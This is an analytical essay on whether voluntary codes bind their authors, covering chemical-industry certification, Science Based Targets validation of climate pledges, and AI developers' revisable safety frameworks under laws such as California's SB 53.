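### What outside certification added

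The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme soon afterwards. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed outside certification.

Making certification mandatory came close to testing one missing feature. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared those in the programme with other chemical plants before and after the change. They also corrected for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third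 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

One reason certification changed so little may be that the programme by then required little beyond the law, which plants outside it also had to obey. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the programme's requirements went beyond government regulation in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had come to require many of the same things. On the second view of strength, the programme had lost most of its depth before the auditors arrived, and they could check companies only against the targets its rules set.

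Yet an audited management system can apparently do some good. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also prescribes procedures rather than pollution levels. It encourages companies to use outside auditors but lets companies declare their own compliance. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American plants and found that certified plants spent less time in violation of government regulations than they would have without certification. They controlled for past violations and for companies' reasons for joining, but had no direct evidence of why the standard worked.

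The difference may lie in who joins. A company seeks ISO 14001 for the certificate, whereas a chemical company may want a trade association's lobbying and accept Responsible Care as a condition of membership. The outcomes were also different, since a company can comply better with the law without lowering its emissions or having fewer accidents.

### Does obligation have a counterpart here?

Corporate codes may have no counterpart to legal obligation, because the company that writes a code is also the one it governs. A company can delete "we shall" from its own code tomorrow, so Lauterpacht's objection to the French reservation applies here too. On this argument, a scorer should enter zero for obligation in every such code and score only precision and delegation.

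One episode suggests that companies find a code much less attractive once others can cite it against them. Kolk and van Tulder report that a single company voluntarily adopted the International Labour Organization's 1977 code for multinationals. Trade unions then used the code against its managers in an industrial dispute, and no other company dared to adopt it.

Obligation can come from sources other than international law. Membership terms, contracts with suppliers and the threat of expulsion can all create it, though they work in different ways.

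| | Code written alone | Code joined | Supplier code in a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The author | Each member | The supplier |
| Who can change it | The author | The sponsor, often with members' votes | The parties, though a large buyer may dictate terms |
| Who can object under the scheme | Nobody, unless the code says so | The sponsor, other members and sometimes customers | The buyer |
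| Worst result under the scheme | Criticism | Loss of membership or label | Loss of the contract, or a lawsuit |

Membership creates a duty to another party only if the sponsor makes the code a condition of joining. The case study of Canada's chemical industry in *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many countries a company could belong to the chemical industry association without adopting Responsible Care. Even where the code is compulsory, the members may control the body that enforces it, as in the American association, whose board consisted of chemical executives. Competition law also limits how far rivals may punish one another.

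The threat of expulsion depends on several things at once. If p is the chance that the sponsor detects a breach, q the chance that it then expels the company, and L the cost of losing membership, the expected penalty is

p × q × L.

Suppose that losing membership would cost a company $10 million, that the sponsor detects half of all breaches and that it expels one in fifty of the offenders it detects. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $100,000. Perfect audits would detect every breach and double the expected penalty to $200,000, which still would not deter a company that saves $1 million by ignoring the rule. These figures are invented, and they leave out embarrassment, which can hurt a company even if it isn't expelled. But they show how certification could fail when a sponsor is unwilling to expel anyone. Kolk and van Tulder's model classes exclusion from membership as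 a mild sanction in any case.

The threat of expulsion is more convincing when a regulator supports it. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer members and they competed less, so the regulator may not explain all of the institute's reported success.

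Supplier contracts come closest to the legal obligation of a treaty, because a court can enforce them. Toffel, Short and Ouellet describe how Apple imposes its supplier code by contract and Gap hires private auditors to check its vendors. But the contract binds the supplier, and the company that wrote the code can usually overlook a violation when it needs the goods. The workers the code protects are seldom parties to the contract. Of the 32 apparel company codes in the OECD review, 12 mentioned ending a contract and 23 mentioned no monitoring system.

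The better argument is therefore that obligation has counterparts in private rules, but a scorer has to find out who owes the duty and to whom. It helps to ask whether the company can release itself from the rule and what it would lose by breaking the rule while still bound. A chemical company in Responsible Care could release itself only by leaving the association, so it was under more obligation than a company that wrote its own code alone, but it had little to lose by staying and doing nothing. A single score for either "sanctions" or "binding" would miss one of these facts.

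Most frontier safety frameworks are codes that a single company writes for itself. The Seoul commitments resemble a code that companies join, except that they set up no association that could expel a signatory. Climate targets validated by an outside body are harder to classify, because the company chooses the target but the validator writes the criteria. A company may also face consequences under consumer or securities law for what it tells the public, even when its code provides for none.

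## Does outside validation strengthen a company's promise? The case of climate targets

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a charity that writes criteria for corporate climate targets and, through a subsidiary, checks companies' targets against them. Its founders include environmental groups, the United Nations Global Compact and CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies. More than 11,000 companies have set targets through it, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. The check is a form of validation, in which a third party confirms that a target meets set criteria. It does not verify performance, so a company with a validated target may still miss it.

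### From commitment to published target

Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, describes the usual process in four steps:

1. The company commits publicly to setting a target, and its name appears at once on SBTi's online dashboard.
2. It has 24 months to submit the target.
3. SBTi compares the target with its criteria and may ask for revisions.
4. If SBTi approves the target, it publishes the approval on the dashboard.

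Outsiders see only the commitment and the approval, so they cannot tell how often SBTi sends a target back.

The criteria require numerical targets, so a promise to "reduce our footprint substantially" would not qualify. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026) summarises the rules of Version 1.3.1, which companies were still using in late 2026. A company's first near-term target must run for five to ten years. It must commit the company to cutting emissions from its own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2) at a pace compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. If emissions elsewhere in the value chain (Scope 3), such as those from suppliers' factories and customers' use of products, exceed 40% of the total, the company needs a target for them too. The company must also set a long-term net-zero target, and it cannot meet its targets by buying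 carbon credits, which are certificates for emission cuts elsewhere.

SBTi used to enforce its 24-month deadline loosely. A 2018 policy let it waive the deadline for companies that showed good faith, and a 2020 policy gave nearly all companies another twelve months. If a company still submitted nothing, SBTi removed it from the dashboard without notice. Since 31 January 2023, SBTi has granted no new case-by-case extensions, and it keeps late companies on the dashboard with the label "commitment removed". They can replace the label by getting a target approved later. SBTi announced the change in November 2022, which gave companies about two months to withdraw without a label.

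### What the validator decides

The validator decides whether a target meets the criteria. It does not approve the company's plan for reaching the target, and under Version 1 it does not decide whether emissions fell. According to SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026), neither SBTi nor any validator it recognises independently verifies the emissions data that companies submit. The validator may therefore approve a target based on understated emissions.

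SBTi's powers fall at very different points on the delegation scales of Abbott and colleagues. Those scales describe states, so the placements are approximate.

| Question | Who decides | Nearest level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| What must a target contain? | SBTi | Rule-making: between technical standards and regulations that a party can opt out of |
| Does this target meet the criteria? | SBTi's subsidiary | Dispute settlement: binding arbitration over the label, non-binding over the target |
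| Has a commitment lapsed? | SBTi | Implementation: monitoring that the public can see |
| Are the emissions data right? | The company, or an assurance firm it hires | No delegation to SBTi |
| Did the company meet its target? | The company, under Version 1 | None |

The second row has two levels because a company whose target fails validation can still publish it. The company only loses the right to call the target SBTi-validated. SBTi therefore has much more authority over its own label than over the company's promise.

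### Who pays the validator and who writes its criteria

Companies pay to have their targets validated. SBTi used to both set the standards and validate the targets, but a subsidiary called SBTi Services now does the validation. Organisations usually separate these roles to avoid a conflict of interest, since an organisation that earns a fee from each applicant has a motive to write criteria that many applicants can meet.

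The separation is incomplete because SBTi owns the subsidiary outright. SBTi Services' *Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024) notes that any profits go to the parent charity, so more validations can still mean more money for the body that writes the criteria. Version 2 refers to "SBTi-recognized" validators, which leaves room for independent ones. But if several validators competed for customers, companies could look for the most lenient.

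The companies that pay SBTi do not directly control its criteria. After public consultations, SBTi's Technical Council approves a new standard and its Board of Trustees adopts it. Companies help draft the standards through expert working groups, alongside academics and campaign groups. Kolk and van Tulder's ranking of monitors places NGOs well above professionals paid by companies, and SBTi has features of both.

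### Lapsed commitments and carbon credits in 2024

Between 2019 and 2021, 1,045 companies joined the Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign. On 7 March 2024, SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 of them, according to its *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024). These included Microsoft, Walmart, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, which showed that SBTi would remove the commitments of even very large companies. Bloomberg's *CO2 Watchdog Delists Net Zero Pledges of More Than 200 Companies* put the number of companies with net-zero pledges at 590, so about 40% had missed SBTi's deadline.

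The companies had some excuse. They joined the campaign before SBTi published its net-zero standard, so they had promised to meet criteria that did not yet exist. About half of those that answered a survey named Scope 3 emissions as an obstacle. Of the 239 companies, 60% already had near-term targets, so most had not left the scheme.

Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) found that only 17 of the 239 companies had obtained validation for a net-zero target since the removal. Unilever still promised net zero by 2039, but under a definition that differs from SBTi's. The retailer Carrefour had another scheme validate its interim targets. A company that loses the label can thus keep its promise and define "net zero" itself, or find another validator.

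On 9 April 2024, SBTi's board of trustees announced that companies would be able to use certificates, including carbon credits, against their Scope 3 emissions. Employees protested that the board had bypassed the normal procedure for changing a standard, and within days the board explained that the existing rules still applied. On the day of the announcement, NewClimate Institute's *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024) warned that proposed rules on carbon credits threatened to nullify companies' commitments. The sustainability consultancy BSR wrote in *1.5°C Targets* that the issue had called SBTi's governance into question.

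Potoski and Prakash had seen this risk in a scheme's sponsor. If the trustees' plan had gone ahead, it might have made companies' Scope 3 targets much easier to meet without changing their wording. SBTi's own staff and outside critics resisted the plan.

### Version 2 and its check on progress

SBTi released Version 2 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026 (Watson, 2026, *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*). In late 2026 the text was final, but companies could not yet submit targets under it. SBTi expects to open submissions in the first quarter of 2027. Companies may then use either version until 31 January 2028, after which Version 2 becomes compulsory for new submissions. Hans and Mooldijk confirm that companies still may not use offsets to meet their targets. Companies can report support for cleaner production elsewhere in their sector, but must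 keep it separate from claims about their own emissions.

The main new feature is an assessment at the end of each five-year target, the first check in SBTi's system on what happened after validation. The company reports on its progress, and larger companies must have an independent third party check the report. A validator then decides whether the company meets SBTi's criteria for this stage.

It is not yet clear how strict the check will be. According to SBTi's *Reporting & Assessing Target Progress* (2026), companies pursue their targets "on a best-efforts basis". A company that misses its target may set a new one if it can show that it used the means within its control and took credible action against the obstacles. SBTi has left the minimum level of progress to a later manual. The best-efforts clause will have some force if validators test whether a company's efforts were reasonable,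 but if they accept any sincere explanation, the check will be little more than the good-faith review that France passed in the Djibouti case.

Version 2 also makes targets harder to compare. A long-term net-zero target is now optional, companies can choose among several kinds of Scope 3 target, and some may leave out emissions from the use of their products. Hans and Mooldijk expect similar companies to receive validation for very different targets. They had a similar complaint about the old version, under which the ultra-fast fashion company Shein obtained the same 1.5°C validation as H&M, although they considered Shein's strategy much weaker. The new standard delegates more to outsiders, but its criteria are less precise in some respects.

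### Do validated companies cut emissions more?

A company that expects its emissions to fall anyway risks the least by asking for validation. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2025), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies cut emissions after making climate commitments, but that companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit. The effect on all companies' combined emissions was small.

Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, addressed this self-selection by matching companies that had validated targets with similar ones that did not. Using data on more than 700 companies, they compared how emissions changed in each group. They found no clear overall effect, though a small share of early adopters improved after four or five years. Most of the companies had set their targets in 2020 or 2021, so a slow effect could still appear. Matching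 also cannot account for features that researchers are unable to observe, such as a manager's private plan to close a coal-fired plant.

Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, separated approval of a target from outside assurance of a company's emissions data. Once they controlled for assurance, they found no evidence that companies with SBTi targets later reduced their emissions. Companies with assurance cut their carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, by 3.3%. They also reported an intensity 9.5% higher than that of their peers, perhaps because auditors find emissions that other companies miss. Companies choose whether to buy assurance, so the more serious ones may buy it more often. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that approving a target can replace checking the data.

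Another approach is to avoid samples of volunteers. In *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied companies that an investor-led project had selected for their size and emissions. They used matching and compared companies that made net-zero pledges, validated or not, at different times. The estimated changes in emissions were mostly downward but too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Some demanding management practices improved, but often before the company announced its pledge, so the pledge may have resulted from the improvement.

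SBTi used to delete lapsed commitments from its list, which created a further bias. A list downloaded in 2021 would have omitted the companies that had dropped out. Kaspereit rebuilt the list month by month from archived web pages and calculated that current data could miss up to a quarter of the early participants. Most of the twenty studies in his review used a single list or companies' own survey answers. Their findings on emissions range from no effect to a reduction of 4 to 15%, and some of the better results may partly reflect the missing dropouts.

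The effects of a voluntary target are also hard to separate from those of government policy. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) describes two otherwise identical companies, one that pays a carbon price and one that has only a voluntary target. If each cut its emissions from 100 to 70, a researcher who overlooked the carbon price would conclude that the target had done nothing, although it had done as much as the price. A researcher could also make the opposite error and credit a target with cuts that a carbon price caused, because a company can set its target at the level the price will force it to reach anyway. Such a target has no depth, even if a validator approves it.

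Together, the studies provide little evidence that validation has produced large emissions cuts so far, but they do not rule out a modest or delayed effect.

### What became of the targets for 2020

Few validated targets have reached their final year, but many older corporate targets have. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) tracked 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Each target covered at least 80% of the company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. The data on outcomes came from the companies' own reports to CDP.

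| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared: the company stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 31% |

Some companies in the last group had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But 63% of the disappeared targets that Jiang and colleagues could check against disclosed emissions would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 companies, about 290 of the 1,041 in total, or 28%, would have missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported a failure.

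Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. On average, failure had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage, although announcing the targets years earlier had improved both the ratings and the tone of coverage. But the share prices of FedEx and Kraft Heinz, two of the three companies in the news, fell by 4 to 6% relative to expectations around the time of the articles. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company may do better to let a target disappear than to admit missing it.

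The study did not test validation, since its sample was not limited to targets that SBTi had approved. The targets were fairly exact, with a percentage, a baseline and a date, yet a third of the companies stopped mentioning them. To strengthen such promises, validation would have to make them harder to drop quietly. SBTi's "commitment removed" label does this before validation. The assessment at the end of each target could do it afterwards, if SBTi publishes the results and companies cannot avoid them by leaving the scheme.

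### A sharper text or an outside interpreter?

Validation can be read mainly as a way to make a promise more precise. The criteria require a company to state what it will cut, by how much and by when, and the validator checks that the target includes these details. Validation can instead be read as giving an outsider the power to interpret the promise, since the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) can reject a company's claim to be "science-based" and label its commitment as lapsed without the company's consent.

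For Version 1, the precision reading fits better. The validator interprets its own criteria when it approves the target, and nobody outside the company interprets the target after that. But precision doesn't fully describe the criteria, because they also require a minimum level of ambition. Freiberg and colleagues, whose work Kaspereit reviews, compared science-based targets with other targets at the same companies and found that targets became harder when companies adopted the standard. Comparing targets within companies rules out many differences between companies as explanations, but the finding doesn't show that emissions fell.

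A researcher could test the precision reading by finding companies that published equally exact and ambitious targets without seeking validation. If their emissions fell as fast as those of validated companies, the wording of the targets, rather than validation, would explain the fall. The 2023 policy change offers a test of the other reading, that companies care about an outsider's judgement. If they do, more of them should have submitted targets on time once SBTi began publicly labelling late companies. Kaspereit's monthly records make the comparison possible, but SBTi tightened its rules on extensions at the same time, so a researcher would have to separate the effects of the two changes.

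SBTi could help show whether validation strengthens targets by publishing how many its validators reject or send back, and what companies change before approval. The most direct evidence won't be available until the first targets under Version 2 expire, probably in the early 2030s. A validator will then have to decide whether a large company that pays it fees made its best efforts even though its emissions rose.

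## Is a developer obliged by a safety policy it can rewrite?

An AI developer can usually remove a promise from its safety policy by publishing a new version, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. A scorer could therefore give every frontier safety framework a zero for obligation. Developers' own descriptions support that score. Anthropic, for example, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and a "living document" that it will continually update. But if every policy scores zero, the obligation score can't distinguish a strict policy from a lax one.

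Early applications of the legalization framework to AI did not face this problem. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) used Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions to compare hard and soft forms of international AI regulation, and proposed organising that regulation around a lead agency. They were choosing a form for rules between governments, which can bind themselves by treaty.

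The case that obligation varies rests partly on law. Legislatures and regulators now attach consequences to what a developer publishes about safety, and more to some sentences than to others. The case also rests on the idea that a promise can bind whoever made it, even if nobody accepted it or gave anything in return. International lawyers have worked out this idea for states in some detail.

### Promises that bind a state without a treaty

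In 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France did not take part, but French officials made several public statements while the case was pending. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced only that France would be "in a position" to move to underground tests after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand two days later added that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the president said he had made it clear that this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed when someone pointed out that he had left out the note's qualification.

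The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France's statements, taken together, bound it, although Australia's attorney-general thought France was still reserving the right to test. A state that makes a public declaration with the intention of being bound is bound by it, even if no other state accepts it, replies or offers something in return. The Court also found that France had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". Since Australia had in effect obtained what it sued for, the Court saw nothing left to decide.

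The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read narrowly. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its own parallel case, and the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

*Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew ten principles from this and other cases. Under the seventh, a declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. Under the tenth, a state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. The commentary adds that a state may otherwise withdraw or amend its declaration. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms on revocation, how far others have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

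The seventh principle requires some precision for a promise to create any obligation, although Abbott and colleagues treated precision and obligation as independent. The tenth treats revocability as a matter of degree. A promise that its author may drop only for good reason is stronger than one its author may drop at will, and scoring both as zero hides that difference.

### Testing the principles on Anthropic's pause commitment

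The Commission's principles apply only to states. Promises made to the world at large are also harder to enforce under domestic law. American courts generally enforce a promise only if its maker received something in return, or if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed. A safety policy is unlikely to give anyone such a claim. But the three questions about revocation are still a useful test of how freely a company treats its own promises, and Anthropic is a good case.

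Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

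Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

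Anthropic does well on the first question, the terms of the declaration. It had always described the policy as something it would revise, and had already revised it three times.

Reliance is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. But the question under the Commission's commentary is whether anyone changed position or suffered harm because of the promise, and their disappointment alone does not show that. An employee who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment might count as having relied on it. So might a government that held back a regulation because developers had promised restraint, though this would be very hard to prove.

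Anthropic's case is weakest on changed circumstances. It concedes in the policy that the situation described there, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so the company was preparing for a change it expected. The promise may also have been about to become more burdensome. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It had concluded that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway.

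The revocation would probably pass the Commission's test, mainly because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise. Other developers have reserved the same right. In the Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, that right covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the most serious promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous.

### Deceptive practices and vague promises

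Although American consumer law does not require a company to have a safety policy, a company that publishes one and doesn't follow it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. For more than two decades, the FTC has used this reasoning against companies that broke their privacy policies.

In one of those cases, Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers, then changed its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The company settled in 2004, so no court ruled on the allegation. The case raises a question close to the International Law Commission's question about reliance, because customers had handed over their information while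 the old promise stood. It is less clear what an AI company's customers hand over in reliance on a promise to pause.

The FTC has also demanded information from AI developers. In 2023 it asked OpenAI about its data security and about false statements its models had generated about people. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test the chatbots for harm, what safeguards they use and what they do with personal information. These demands only gather evidence, so they don't show that any of the companies broke the law, or that the FTC regards a safety framework as a promise to consumers.

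Investors can sue over misleading statements too, and their cases show most clearly how precision can create obligation. Courts dismiss claims based on "puffery", meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the code was aspirational and did not assure investors that everyone would obey it. Another appeals court reached a similar result in 2019 over the insurer Cigna's general statements about its commitment to compliance. It contrasted them with what JinkoSolar, a Chinese manufacturer, had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour monitoring teams. The same court had let investors sue JinkoSolar in 2014 because those details could mislead them if the company knew the measures were failing.

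By this reasoning, promising that "we will have outside experts test every model before release" could expose a developer to a lawsuit, while saying "we are committed to responsible development" carries very little legal risk. A scorer who bases the obligation score on this legal risk and then adds a precision score will partly count precision twice. The law also gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove exact promises, because nobody can accuse a developer of breaking a commitment that it has said in writing it cannot make.

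### Laws that require a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes it harder for developers to avoid liability by promising nothing. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and, as Singhal notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

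A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of a material change. Zhu points out that the law doesn't require the justification to identify each changed commitment. The law also leaves most of the content to the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes the provision under which a framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics. A developer must therefore describe and follow an approach to a danger threshold, but it decides how strict that approach is.

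The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer could not have changed that duty by rewriting its policy. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

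The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to adopt and implement a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework and to send each update to the EU's AI Office. They decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, though the AI Office can question their reasoning. A developer can revoke less under this arrangement than under the American laws, because the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks if it rewrites its framework or leaves the Code.

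| Law | Must the developer keep its policy? | Must it publish the policy? | Must it be truthful about it? | Must it explain changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices | Indirectly, if breaking it deceives consumers | No | Yes | Only if silence would be deceptive or unfair |
| Securities fraud law | No | No | Yes, if investors could reasonably rely on the statement | Only if silence would mislead investors |
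| California's SB 53 | Yes, while the text is in force | Yes | Yes | Yes, within thirty days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Yes | Yes | Broadly as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | To the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office |

The table raises the question of which document counts as the policy. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some regulatory requirements, but it will use separate documents where the law requires more or something different. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves this purpose. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. Its older policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

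If the legal duty to comply covers only the separate document, a developer could put its cautious promises there and keep its ambitious ones in a policy that it has no statutory duty to follow. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to the ambitious policy, but it is a weaker protection. The public can also trace changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy more easily than changes to its compliance framework. Anthropic keeps every earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, while Zhu found that it had withdrawn three earlier texts of the compliance framework and left only a list of what had changed.

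### Promises that depend on competitors

Individual clauses also differ in how much they oblige a developer. In Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, an appendix sets out three scenarios in place of the general pause commitment. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all such competitors can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it must. In the third, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will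 then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes the opposite approach to competitors. It sets requirements for safeguards, but OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" them if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI presented this as a response to changes in the industry. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

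Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. An obvious worry is that if every developer adopted a similar one, they could all lower their safeguards until they were only slightly above those of the least careful company. The four conditions limit this, but the company itself judges whether three of them are met. An outsider can easily check only whether OpenAI acknowledged the adjustment in public. That condition works like France's duty to give reasons in the Djibouti case.

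The next table rates each clause at the nearest level of Abbott and colleagues' obligation scale, as if it were part of a treaty. The ratings don't account for the companies' general right to revise their policies, which would lower every rating.

| Clause | Status | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Removed in February 2026 | Near the top: a duty that applies whatever competitors do |
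| Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead and cannot show that risk is contained | In force | Third: a contingent duty |
| OpenAI will meet its safeguard requirements but may adjust them if a competitor lacks comparable ones | Latest published version | Third: a duty with an escape clause |
| Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard | In force | Fourth: a duty only to try |
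| Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry | In force | Lowest: an explicit refusal to be bound |

The two clauses on the third level have different defaults. OpenAI's requirements apply unless it establishes that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors. Suppose a developer can find out what its competitors are doing in three cases out of ten. OpenAI's requirements would apply in at least seven of the ten, and Anthropic's duty to delay in at most three. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. OpenAI's wording is stronger on this point, even though critics singled it out as a loophole. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but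 this would be hard to break because it only commits Anthropic to considering a pause.

OpenAI's clause may not last. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level, the first of the company's models to reach it, and still linked to the April 2025 framework, which appears to be the latest published version. The rewrite could make the framework stricter, since OpenAI wrote that a model at the critical level needs stronger safeguards. Even so, the company began revising its rules just as one of their highest thresholds was about to apply.

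### How hard the text is to change

Safety policies should not all score zero just because developers can rewrite them. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks while the text is in force, but it does not cover smaller developers. A scorer can also compare how difficult companies under the same law have made it to change their own policies.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and cannot veto a change. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences, which is stricter than California's thirty-day limit. But the company can publish a change and rely on it the same day. A rule that delayed any weakening of the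 policy for ninety days, or kept it from applying to models already in training, would strengthen Anthropic's obligation without any change in the law. The rule would also have to cover its own repeal, or the board could repeal it and weaken the safeguards the next day.

A scorer could therefore make two entries, one for the legal duty to keep the text and one for the consent, notice and reasons needed to change it. The first will be the same for most large American developers, but the second will vary more, and readers can find much of it in the policies.

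### The ruling that would settle it

The most useful test would be a case in which a developer weakens a specific promise shortly before doing what the old text forbade. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release. The company deletes the requirement on Monday, releases a model without outside testing on Tuesday and publishes its justification three weeks later. California's attorney general then sues the company for failing to comply with its framework.

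If the court accepts the Monday edit as a complete defence, the duty to comply will last only until the company finds it inconvenient, and the defenders of a zero score will be nearly right. If the court holds that a developer cannot excuse its conduct with a last-minute change or a justification that gives no real reason, California will have something close to the international rule against arbitrary revocation. The lawsuit could also show whether the duty covers a policy like the Responsible Scaling Policy or only the document a company writes for the regulator.

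An FTC complaint that treated a broken safety promise as deception would be weaker evidence, because companies usually settle such complaints before a judge rules on them. But a settlement can include an order that binds the company for twenty years. If the order required a developer to follow its safety policy and to get the agency's approval before weakening it, the developer could no longer release itself from the promise.

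## Who decides whether an AI developer has kept its safety policy?

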